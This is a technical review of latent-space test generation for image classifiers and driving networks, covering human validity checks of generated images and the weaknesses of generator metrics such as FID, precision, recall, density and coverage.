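Dola, McDaniel and colleagues measured variety using three properties of digits that people can understand, including brightness and orientation. Variety increased when they covered combinations of more dimensions or used more intervals, but both changes also produce many more tests, so some increase would be expected anyway. Rare codes gave more varied digits than central codes did with a similar number of tests. This result is more informative, provided that the images were still digits.

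### Whether rare codes reveal more faults

The most striking result concerns the number of faults in different shells. A fault here is a disagreement between CIT4DNN's two comparison networks, and the figures are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Faults in the central 99% | Faults in the rarest shell | Most disagreement possible on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) | 2.4% |
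| Clothing | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) | 14.2% |
| House numbers | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) | 8.3% |
| Runway images | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) | – |
| Simulated driving | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) | – |

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues conclude that faults become denser as inputs become rarer. The fault rate almost quadrupled for digits, rose by about a third for house numbers and runway images, rose slightly for clothing and did not rise for driving. They suggest that driving showed no increase because the number of tests hardly grew, but the number of house-number tests hardly grew either, and the faults there rose by 32%.

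The increases may occur because the networks saw few unusual images in training and handle them badly, which would be a real weakness and would justify testing rare codes. They could also come from the decoder. If the codes matched the prior perfectly, only about six of the 60,000 training digits would lie outside the central 99.99%. The decoder has therefore had very little training in that region and may produce shapes that are not clearly any digit. Two networks will often classify such a shape differently, although neither is wrong.

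A larger share of ambiguous images in the rarer shells could account for the digit result. Suppose the networks disagree on 5.2% of clear digits in every shell and on half of all ambiguous images. If about 32% of the images in the rarest shell were ambiguous, the disagreement rate there would be 19.6%, even if the networks handled real digits no differently. Distant codes plausibly do produce fewer valid images, since pulling codes towards the average tended to produce more of them in the truncation experiment by Merabishvili and colleagues.

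The last column of the table suggests that the problem starts well before the rarest shell. Two classifiers can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate on real test images can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For the digit networks, this limit is 0.95% + 1.47% = 2.4%, but they disagreed on 5.2% of the generated digits from the central region. The disagreement rates for clothing and house numbers also exceed their limits. Covering arrays spread tests fairly evenly across equally probable combinations, so an excess of unusual combinations probably doesn't fully explain the gap. The generated images probably differ from the real ones in ways that confuse the networks.

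Dola, McDaniel and colleagues checked realism with automatic scores and by eye, but the automatic scores covered only the central 99% of the latent distribution. They expected inputs generated from codes too far from the center to stop resembling the training data, and planned to study where this happens.

The rarest shell also mixes codes near the origin with codes far from it. For the nine-dimensional digit model, it has an inner band about 0.4 to 0.75 from the origin, where every coordinate is close to zero, and an outer band starting at about 6, where a typical coordinate is at least two standard deviations from zero. Few intervals lie within reach of the inner band, so the outer band probably supplies most of the tests, but the published counts combine the two.

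The oracle could create a false increase in errors, but it could also hide a real one because it misses errors that the networks share, which may be more common on unusual images. In the driving task, it also misses cases where the road bends sharply and one network turns far too little, because both steering angles still have the same sign. The driving VAE was also poor. Only 27% of real test images had a generated image close by, compared with 75% for digits, so its rare and central images may not have differed much.

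People could settle much of this by labelling a few hundred images from each shell without knowing which shell they came from. The fault rate among images they could identify would show whether the networks really do worse on rare inputs. Under the prior, the rarest shell would account for only about 1/2,700 as many disagreements as the central region, so a high fault rate in a rare shell would not mean that most failures occur there.

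### From small images to a safety-critical camera

All these experiments used small images at some stage. The digits are 28 by 28 pixels and the runway images 16 by 32. For ImageNet, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 before training the VAE, while the tested networks received images of 224 by 224. The VAE's images therefore had about 2% as many pixels. An object seven pixels wide in the network's image is one pixel wide in the VAE's, so a distant pedestrian could appear or disappear without moving the image to another cell.

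The MNIST benchmark is small, but its result is enough to show that choosing tests for latent coverage does not always find more failures than choosing them at random. Benchmarks with known features can also show how a measure works, as the rotated squares did. But these small benchmarks can't set a coverage target for a camera-based system, because the score depends on the VAE and the direction of the effect on failures changed between digits and driving.

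The driving experiment by Byun and colleagues is closest to the camera's situation, since it used dashboard images collected separately from the training data. A developer could repeat it with full-size footage from the vehicle's own camera, including conditions that the VAE never saw. The developer could select equal numbers of images by latent coverage, at random and by the network's uncertainty, then have people label them all. This would show whether latent coverage finds failures on that camera that the other two methods miss.

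## Human judgement of tests generated from latent codes

A misclassified generated image shows an error in the tested network only if the image is valid and still matches its label. Otherwise the error is in the generator. People usually have to look at the image to tell which.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the task. A picture of a car is invalid for a network that classifies animals, although the network will still assign it an animal label because it accepts any image of the right size. They also distinguish validity from realism, since a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A human judgement that a test image is valid therefore doesn't show that a camera would ever produce it.

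### How search in latent space works

CIT4DNN chooses its codes without looking at the tested network. Search methods use the network's answers to decide where to look next. In SINVAD, which Kang, Feldt and Yoo describe in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, the program encodes a real image x₀ with a VAE and creates a population of codes around it. It decodes each code into an image x and scores it:

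$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } N(x)=N(x_0)\\ |E(x)-E(x_0)| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

N is the tested network's answer, E is the encoder's code, and lower scores are better. The program therefore looks for an image that changes the network's answer while staying as close as possible to the original. It keeps the ten best codes and makes new ones by joining the first part of one to the last part of another, adding noise, and resetting some coordinates to their starting values.

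The genetic algorithm of Maryam and colleagues uses the network's confidence σᵢ in each class i:

$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x)$$

The score is positive while the network gives the expected answer and negative once it doesn't, and the search stops when the score turns negative. Until then, each round keeps the 10 best of 25 codes and replaces the other 15 with combinations of those 10. The search also mutates each new code from z to z + δε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and δ is the step size. If the best score hasn't improved since the last round, δ doubles, and when the score improves again, δ returns to its initial value.

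Finally, the program clamps the new codes by moving any coordinate outside the range observed during the generator's training to the nearest bound. Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this was essential for validity. But clamping treats each coordinate separately. In a GAN with 100 standard Gaussian dimensions, a code with every coordinate equal to 3 would probably be left unchanged, although its length is 30 and nearly all random codes have a length of about 10.

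In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) keep the search near well-trained regions in another way. They look for codes u that make the tested network uncertain, but add a plausibility score, the sum of exp(−uᵢ²) over all dimensions, which is highest at the centre of the latent space. This discourages strange images but does little to prevent wrong labels, because the expected label is the class they gave the conditional VAE, and a code near the centre can still decode to a different digit.

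SINVAD tends to end close to the network's decision boundary because it minimises distance from the original, and the algorithm of Maryam and colleagues tends to end there because it stops at the first wrong answer. If the network is good, its boundary between 4s and 9s runs through shapes that people find ambiguous too. Kang and colleagues regard this as a strength. They argue that a search confined to realistic images can confuse a good network only with images that are truly confusing, while a search over pixels can fool it with noise that people ignore.

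Their human study tested this argument on handwritten digits and letters, with about 300 participants for each. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much an image resembled each of two classes, such as 7 and 9. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the ratings. Each original image was compared with the versions of it produced by SINVAD and two pixel-based attacks. SINVAD's version was the most confusing in 55% of cases for digits and 58% for letters.

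The study supports the claim that SINVAD's latent space follows human perception, but also shows why SINVAD's output is hard to use as a count of failures. An image with the highest possible confusion score looks equally like a 7 and a 9, so a network that answers "9" has made no clear mistake. To check that the images weren't meaningless, Kang and colleagues added the two ratings, which averaged 6.12 in total for SINVAD's digits and 6.24 for real ones. However, a perfect 7 gets 5 + 1 = 6, and a shape that half resembles both digits gets 3 + 3 = 6, so the sum excludes random noise but not half-formed digits.

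### Fifteen generators and 364 assessors

Maryam and colleagues asked people what the generated images showed. They trained or fine-tuned a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model for each of five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. Each of the 15 generators produced 100 starting images. The search started only from images that the tested network classified correctly, and ran for up to 250 rounds on each. They ran it with two initial step sizes, one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the range of code values.

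For every misclassified image, two people on a crowdsourcing platform chose the class it showed or said that it didn't belong to the task. The study involved 364 assessors, all of whom had passed an attention check. Each entry below gives the number of misclassified images, then how many of these were valid, then how many of the valid ones had kept their label:

| Task | Generator | Usable starting images | Small steps | Large steps |
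|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VAE | 99 | 4 → 2 → 2 | 99 → 73 → 36 |
| | GAN | 99 | 8 → 6 → 5 | 96 → 67 → 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 44 → 20 → 6 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | VAE | 66 | 33 → 17 → 7 | 66 → 26 → 8 |
| | GAN | 84 | 36 → 11 → 5 | 83 → 30 → 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 66 → 26 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 → 17 → 5 | 39 → 12 → 4 |
| | GAN | 69 | 46 → 21 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 |
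| | Diffusion | 87 | 78 → 47 → 29 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | VAE | 14 | 14 → 11 → 9 | 14 → 14 → 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 → 63 → 23 | 85 → 71 → 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 86 → 79 → 39 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | VAE | 25 | 25 → 23 → 21 | 25 → 20 → 15 |
| | GAN | 99 | 87 → 77 → 36 | 99 → 86 → 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 71 → 70 → 65 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

On CIFAR-10 with large steps, the GAN and the diffusion model both produced a misclassified image from every usable starting image. But people confirmed only 5 of the GAN's 69 apparent failures (7%), compared with 37 of the diffusion model's 87 (43%). The benchmark's text reports that the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels here, but by these counts it preserved about seven times as many.

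The best generator depended on the task. Diffusion models produced the most confirmed failures for photographs but did badly on digits, perhaps because Stable Diffusion was originally trained on colour images. Many of the failures produced by the ImageNet VAEs were genuine, but the tested network correctly classified only 14 of the 100 starting images of teddy bears and 25 of those of pizzas, so the search had few starting points.

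A generator given the desired class didn't always produce images of that class during the search. The GAN received "teddy bear" as an input throughout, but 48 of the 71 valid images it produced with large steps did not keep that label.

Over all 15 generators, people confirmed 271 of 715 misclassifications (38%) as genuine failures with small steps and 363 of 1,104 (33%) with large ones. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harmed validity or labels. The totals mostly support this, since larger steps produced more genuine failures at a slightly lower rate. An exception was house numbers from the diffusion model, where larger steps raised misclassifications from 66 to 95 but reduced confirmed failures from 15 to 4.

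Maryam and colleagues excluded images from the valid count when the two assessors disagreed about validity, but the published percentages still divide by all misclassified images. Some of the 47 GAN-generated CIFAR-10 images dropped at this step may therefore be disputed rather than clearly invalid. However, agreement required only that both assessors chose some class from the task, so a shape that one called a 4 and the other a 9 would still count as valid.

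### Automatic checks that miss invalid images

Human labelling is slow, so testers want to remove invalid images automatically. Riccio and Tonella compared the judgements of two automated validators with those of 220 human assessors. Both validators use a VAE trained on the same data as the tested network and reject images that the VAE reconstructs badly. DAIV sets its rejection threshold using examples from an unrelated dataset, while SelfOracle uses the spread of reconstruction errors on the training data.

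The test images came from five tools. Each tool made 100 misclassified versions of the digit 5 for MNIST and another 100 for house numbers, and all but one made 20 pizzas for ImageNet. The validators accepted 84% of the images overall and agreed with people on 78%. Two of the tools use generative models: SINVAD, and Feature Perturbations, which changes the outputs of a GAN's early layers. DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to pixels, is a useful comparison:

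| Tool | Task | Images on which both people agreed | Valid, of those | Label kept, of the valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | Digits | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| | House numbers | 74% | 90% | 9% |
| | Pizzas | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Digits | 94% | 99% | 54% |
| | House numbers | 75% | 81% | 46% |
| | Pizzas | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DLFuzz | Digits | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | House numbers | 73% | 96% | 50% |
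| | Pizzas | 100% | 100% | 95% |

SINVAD's house numbers show that an image's validity is poor evidence that its label is correct. People agreed that 67 of the 100 images were valid, but only about six of these still showed a 5. The others looked like real house numbers with a different digit, so a network that read them correctly would have failed the test.

Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly on house numbers and pizzas because, unlike Feature Perturbations, it didn't keep the generator's internal values within the range observed in training. This may explain the pizzas, but such limits don't fully solve the problem, since Feature Perturbations still failed to preserve the label of almost half its digits.

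The 78% agreement also overstates how useful the validators were for latent-space testing. People judged 26 of the images from SINVAD and Feature Perturbations to be invalid, and both validators accepted all 26. The validators scored 90% on SINVAD's house numbers only because they accepted every image and 90% of the images people agreed on were valid. Most of their correct rejections were of house numbers from a tool that redraws digits as black-and-white outlines.

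Riccio and Tonella attribute the validators' failure on ImageNet to the variety of its photographs. A VAE that has learned so many textures and edges can reconstruct almost any picture, including an incoherent patchwork of familiar parts. On digits, the validators often made the opposite error, rejecting legible digits because the background wasn't completely black. Such a filter checks whether an image resembles the training data, but not whether its label is correct. A generator trained on the same data tends to ensure that resemblance anyway.

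### Newer generators and their checks

Recent generators find more failures, but their developers differ in how thoroughly they check these failures. Mimicry, the tool in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024), mixes the StyleGAN features of two classes to find images near the boundary between them. The study reports high validity as long as people can perceive the class. When the classes have little in common, the mixture may be an object that nobody recognises, and assessing validity becomes harder for people too. The study suggests using language models as additional judges.

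HyNeA, the diffusion-based tool of Weissl and colleagues, tries to preserve the label by penalising pixel differences from the starting image. On ImageNet, people judged that 78.7% of its misclassified images still showed the original class, compared with 28.7% for Mimicry and 46.3% for the diffusion generator of Maryam and colleagues. HyNeA's images also scored higher for realism, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 and 0.44 for the other two.

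HyNeA beat Mimicry by a large margin, but in a small study. Twenty people gave usable responses, and their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.336 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They saw 20 images from each of HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from the other diffusion generator. Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with their own to make the comparison fair, which may partly explain why Mimicry did worse than its developers had reported. They asked participants whether a named class was present, which is an easier test to pass than having participants choose the class from a list.

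Weissl and colleagues used human assessors only for ImageNet. For faces and driving scenes, they chose settings using FID because its rank correlation with human ratings of realism on ImageNet was 0.82. But FID doesn't measure whether an image still matches its label. In the driving scenes, HyNeA changes the image until an object detector's confidence in a chosen class, such as cars, drops. If the change removes a small, distant car, the detector is correct not to report it. The pixel penalty does little to prevent such removals, since a small car occupies few pixels.

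By default, Latte, the tool in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, moves 30% of the way from a real image's code towards the code of an image from another class. When testing a single network, it counts any change from the network's original prediction as a failure. The study treats these failures as signs of unstable decisions, not definite errors. This description is fair, but it means the failure counts are hard to compare with error rates.

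Latte can also compare two networks. Two networks that classify digits, with accuracies of 99.04% and 98.67%, disagreed on 2,756 of 10,000 Latte images. On real test images they could disagree on at most 2.3%. Some of the extra disagreement is expected from a search for weaknesses, but some probably comes from images that have moved too close to the other class. The study measures that movement with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, rather than human labels. As Latte goes further, both the distance from the original image and the number of failures grow. A small distance doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct, because closing the top of a 4 changes few pixels and may turn it into a 9.

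Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, compute adversarial examples in the latent space of a conditional VAE trained on digits or German traffic signs. They find up to 75 times as many failing tests as random sampling does. This doesn't mean 75 times as many faults, because a search for images that the network doesn't assign to the requested class also finds codes where the decoder draws the wrong sign. Speth and colleagues also group the failures by latent code and describe the groups as potential defects that need further analysis. This reduces the human checking needed, since a person can look at a few images from each group before anyone retrains the network.

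### What label errors do to a cell's failure rate

A tester who reports a failure rate for each latent cell usually draws random codes from the cell, decodes them and counts the wrong answers. Suppose that a share b of the cell's images are bad, meaning that they are invalid or show the wrong class. Let r be the network's true failure rate on the good images, and s the share of bad images that the oracle records as failures. The reported rate is

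$$R=(1-b)\,r+b\,s$$

The share of bad images reported as failures, s, is close to 1 when those images clearly show another class, because an accurate network outputs the class shown, which doesn't match the oracle's label. Suppose the network fails on 1% of good images in each of two cells, and s = 0.9 in both. If 1% of the images in the first cell and 10% in the second are bad, the reported failure rates are 1.9% and 9.9%. The tester would conclude that the network fails about five times as often in the second cell, when the only difference is that the generator produces more bad images there.

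Training the network better can't correct this. If its true failure rate in the second cell fell from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 9.9% to 9.1%, and even a perfect network would have a reported rate of 9%.

The formula also helps to explain the heavy losses in the benchmark. In the second cell, only one image in ten is bad, but bad images cause ten of every eleven reported failures. A search returns only apparent failures, so most of its results in that cell would be false. The problem grows as networks improve, because real failures become rarer while bad images remain. Riccio and Tonella had earlier found, using human assessors, that failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the tested network was of high quality.

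Using a classifier to discard bad images, by keeping only those it confidently assigns to the requested class, can make the measured failure rate too low. If the classifier is the tested network itself, the filter removes every failure by definition. A separate classifier is better but still removes hard cases, since images that are difficult for one network are often difficult for another. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 good images are easy, with a failure rate of 0.2%, and 100 are hard, with a failure rate of 10%. The true rate is then 1.2%. A filter that keeps all the easy images but only 30 of the hard ones reduces it to 0.5%. The filter has the most effect in cells with many hard images, such as those for night or fog, where the tester most needs the result.

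Comparing two networks on the same cell is safer than interpreting either network's rate alone, because bad images raise both rates. Kang and colleagues used such a comparison to detect faulty training. They swapped some labels between pairs of classes, such as 0 and 1, then measured how much more often SINVAD could turn one class into the other than with a properly trained network. For swaps of up to 10%, this increase correlated with the share of swapped labels at 0.877, compared with 0.525 for ordinary test errors. Subtracting the rate for the properly trained network cancels label errors that affect both networks equally.

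To estimate the rate itself, people have to label a sample from each cell, including apparent passes, without knowing the requested class. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 random images from a cell are apparent failures. People label all 50 and find 10 genuine failures, 30 images of another class that the network named correctly, and 10 unrecognisable images. They also label 100 of the 950 apparent passes. Of these, 97 are correct, two are unrecognisable, and one shows a different class from the one that was requested and that the network predicted.

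That one image among the 100 passes scales up to about 9.5 hidden failures among all 950. The estimated rate is then 19.5 failures among 971 recognisable images, or 2%, instead of the reported 5%. If people had found no such images among the 100 passes, the estimate would be about 1%, and if they had found two, it would be about 3%.

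## Measuring the generator: precision, recall and related scores

People who label generated images can find the bad ones, but they can't see which images the generator never produces. To find what is missing, testers compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. For the usual scores, they first pass every image through a feature network, most often a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Each image can then be treated as a point, and the scores differ in how they compare the generated points with the real ones.

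### One number for two kinds of fault

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) takes its features from a classifier called Inception-V3. It fits a Gaussian to each cloud and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of the real (r) or generated (g) features. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)².

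Suppose this feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images. One generator has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, so it almost never produces values beyond ±2, where 4.6% of real images lie. Another has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, so it produces values beyond ±3 about 17 times as often as real images do. Both have a distance of 0.25, although the first generator leaves images out and the second makes unrealistic ones.

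*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in practice. Two versions of the face generator StyleGAN had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made faces that were nearly all visibly broken. Another generator, BigGAN, had a good FID for lemons and broccoli even though it missed much of their variation. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so missing most of that variation worsens the FID only a little. A generator of motorway scenes, which also look much alike, might get a good FID for the same reason.

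### Four scores on five points

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measure the two faults separately. They draw a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that lie in at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real points that lie in at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated points.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real points. With N real points Xᵢ, M generated points Yⱼ, and B(Xᵢ) for the ball around Xᵢ, they are

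$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i: Y_j\in B(X_i)\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i:\text{some }Y_j\in B(X_i)\}$$

Density counts how many of the balls around real points each generated point falls in. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated point. Coverage doesn't use latent codes, so the name "generator coverage" helps distinguish it from latent coverage where both appear.

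As an example, take one feature and k = 2. The real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and an outlier at 12, and the generated points are 3.8, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The balls around the first four real points run from −2 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 1 to 5. The outlier's second-nearest neighbour is 10 away, so its ball runs from 2 to 22 and contains every generated point. The table also gives the scores without the outlier:

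| Score | With the real outlier | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5/5 = 1.0 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Density | 6/10 = 0.6 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| Recall | 3/5 = 0.6 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Generator coverage | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

One unusual real image raises precision from 0.2 to 1. Density also rises, but less sharply, because a point in only one ball contributes 1/k.

Recall has the opposite weakness. The generated point at 3.8 is far from the others, so its ball extends from 0.6 to 7.0 and includes the real points 1, 2 and 3, although the generator has made nothing like 1 or 2. Generator coverage avoids that mistake but counts the outlier at 12 as covered, even though the nearest generated point is 3 away.

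### What moves the scores

Naeem and colleagues tested how outliers affect the scores for generated faces and bedrooms. Adding roughly the most unusual tenth of the generated images raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme example of this weakness, in which a generator outputs only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Each ball then reaches across the whole dataset, so precision and recall are both 1.

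A larger k makes the balls larger, which raises precision and recall. In the five-point example, recall is 0.4 for k = 1, 0.6 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. They used 50,000 images of each kind because that was the standard for FID.

Removing generated images can wrongly raise recall. In the example, deleting generated points 7 and 8 leaves the rest farther apart, which enlarges their balls and raises recall from 0.6 to 1. *M3-Score* (2026) reports the same effect in generated radiology images, where removing 80% of the generated set raised recall at one layer of the feature network from 0.086 to 0.308. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that recall also varies between repeated samples from one generator about twice as much as simple counting error would predict, because every new sample moves all the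 balls. Precision and coverage don't have this problem.

Even a perfect generator doesn't score 1 on every measure. Naeem and colleagues drew two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. They could find no simple formula for these values. For coverage there is one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}]=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

With equal, large samples, this is close to 1 − 1/2^k for any data, or 0.969 for k = 5. A tester can compare a generator's coverage with this ceiling. Recall has no such ceiling. The best generators of ImageNet photographs listed in *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reach a recall of 0.62, but a tester can't tell from that figure alone whether they miss 38% of the photographs or far fewer.

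Recall also depends little on how often the generator produces each kind of output. Naeem and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits and gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Recall hardly changed until zeros made up more than 90% of the set, whereas coverage fell steadily.

The choice of feature network can affect the scores more than any of the factors above. For digits from a GAN, density was 0.047 with a network trained on photographs and 0.491 with an untrained network with random weights. For pictures of sound recordings, coverage rose from 0.020 with the trained network to 0.653 with the untrained one. Each comparison used the same pictures, so the scores depend on the feature network as well as the generator.

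Published precision and recall scores are hard to compare because papers compute them differently. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) uses Inception-V3 features and k = 3. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) uses features from a newer network, DINOv2, with k = 5, and checks only whether each point lies in the ball around its nearest neighbour.

With fixed settings, the scores can still show when a change makes samples less varied but no more realistic. When Naeem and colleagues restricted the codes of a digit VAE to the centre of its latent space, as truncation does, coverage (variety) fell from 0.411 to 0.291, while density (realism) stayed at about 0.21.

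### Do the scores agree with people?

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison with human judgement, in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They tested 41 generators trained on four image collections by showing single images, some generated and some real, to more than 1,000 paid participants and asking whether each was real. They collected 207,000 answers and considered a generator more realistic the more often people mistook its images for real ones.

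Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four collections, yet FID frequently ranked GANs higher. This is partly because of which parts of a picture Inception-V3 responds to. Stein and colleagues traced the parts that affected FID and found that in a portrait they were usually outside the face, while in a bedroom they were concentrated on a single object. In a road scene, such a network might respond to a lorry but barely to the pedestrian beside it.

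Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, which was trained on a large, varied set of unlabeled images, made the Fréchet distance agree with human judgments, but precision still didn't track realism consistently. Stein and colleagues conclude that precision and recall also measure things other than realism and variety, respectively.

They also found that most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10 reproduced some training images almost pixel for pixel. A generator that only copied its training set could do very well on all the scores above, but it would give a tester no new tests.

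Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that every current score of this kind is flawed. They collected failures that others had reported, added new ones, and turned them into simple checks on artificial data for which the right answer is known. Density passed 18 of the 30 criteria, and no score passed more. Coverage passed 13.

Every score failed one check that is especially relevant to safety, in which the real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and match in all the others. The scores hardly change because they depend on distances between points, which combine the differences in all dimensions. In 1,000 standard Gaussian dimensions, two random points have a squared distance of about 2,000. Shifting one point by ten standard deviations in a single dimension adds about 100, which increases the distance by only 2.5%. If only one feature records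 whether a traffic light is red, a generator that never draws red lights may get nearly the same score as one that does.

Räisä and colleagues also found that dataset size still affected many scores at around 10,000 points. They advise against using any of the scores to decide whether a generator is good, as opposed to which of two generators is better. They accept that their artificial checks use simpler data than real images, but doubt that a score that fails on simple data will work on complicated data. This warning seems right, though a failed check matters only if the tester's data share the property being checked.

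### Repairs

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) limits the influence of single points. For density, it caps each real ball at the median ball size and each generated image's score at 1. In the five-point example, the outlier's ball shrinks to the interval from 10 to 14, which contains no generated images, and density drops from 0.6 to 0.1 before a final rescaling.

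The effect on real data can be just as large. One CIFAR-10 generator had a density of 2.47, well above what a perfect generator would score. Four unusual photographs, including a toy ship on a stand and a cat on an object of the same colour, each had more than 10,000 generated images in its ball. With the new limits, the density was 0.00.

Salvy and colleagues also calibrate both scores so that a set of 40% real images and 60% noise scores 0.4. The best CIFAR-10 generators score about 0.4. This calibration answers part of the objection from Räisä and colleagues, since it gives the number a fixed meaning. But it relies on mixtures of real images and noise, which differ from the output of a generator that leaves out every night scene.

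In *GICDM*, the same three researchers (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) deal with hubs, points that are near neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, and a single generated hub can cover many real images that it doesn't resemble. In one set of bedroom pictures, a hub lay in the balls of 64 real images before GICDM rescaled the distances and in the balls of four afterwards.

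The GICDM correction can reverse a conclusion. Guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model's images more typical and less varied, should lower coverage. For one ImageNet model, guidance raised clipped coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without the correction but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with the correction. On the checks of Räisä and colleagues, the correction raised the number of passes from 18 to 23 for clipped density and from 18 to 22 for clipped coverage. New proposals continue to appear, such as *CADMA* (2026), so a tester should record which version of a score produced a result.

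### A driving generator with 27% and 100% coverage

The CIT4DNN study contains both kinds of coverage. Dola and colleagues measured the generator coverage of several VAEs against held-out test images, with k = 5 and a network trained on photographs. They then built the tests from the best type of VAE:

| Dataset | Generator coverage, basic VAE | Generator coverage, VAE used for tests | Three-way latent coverage of the tests |
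|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.145 | 0.751 | 100% |
| Clothing | 0.322 | 0.574 | 100% |
| House numbers | 0.452 | 0.769 | 100% |
| Runway images | 0.003 | 0.897 | 100% |
| Simulated driving | 0.059 | 0.274 | 100% |

For driving, the 26,028 tests covered every three-way combination of latent intervals, but only 27.4% of the 2,451 held-out images had a generated image in their balls. Both results are possible because latent coverage is computed from the chosen codes, not the decoded images. With the basic driving VAE, generator coverage was 5.9%, but a covering array would still have given 100% latent coverage.

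Sample size alone is unlikely to explain the low figure. Dola and colleagues do not state how many generated images they compared with the 2,451 real ones, but by the formula above, a perfect generator would score about 0.60 with 500 generated images and 0.97 with 2,451. Its score would fall to 0.274 only if there were about 160.

The generator may produce some of the 73% of driving scenes counted as missed, because a VAE tends to blur its images, and a blurred image of the right bend may have features far from those of the sharp one. A tester could separate blurred scenes from missing ones by encoding the held-out images, decoding them and measuring the coverage of the results. If coverage is still low, the decoder can't reproduce these scenes well even from suitable codes. If it is high, the decoder can reproduce them, and the problem lies in the codes sampled from the prior.

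Choosing codes with a covering array can't make up for a weak generator. Dola and colleagues compared samples of 500 CIT4DNN tests with 500 random images from the same VAE and found similar density, coverage and FID. They conclude that the tests are as realistic as anything the VAE can generate, but the VAE's driving images are only modestly realistic.

Which figure matters depends on the claim. The 100% is enough to support a claim that the tests exercised every combination of three latent intervals. Reporting a failure requires neither figure, provided that people confirm that the image is valid and has the right label. Generator coverage matters most when a tester wants to treat a long run of passes as evidence that the network works well, because the passes provide little evidence about images unlike any the generator makes. Even a generator coverage of 1 would have applied here only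 to the simulator that supplied the held-out images.

### What a score can add to an assurance argument

Developers use an assurance argument to set out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose they want to include the generator's coverage of 0.95, measured on 10,000 frames from the vehicle's own camera. Suppose also that a particular dangerous situation appears in one frame in 100,000, or about one frame an hour at 30 frames a second.

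There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 frames contain no example of the danger. Even in a much larger sample, a generator that never produced the danger would lose only 0.00001 of its coverage score. With 10,000 frames and a coverage of 0.95, the sampling error is about 0.002, which is 200 times as large as that loss.

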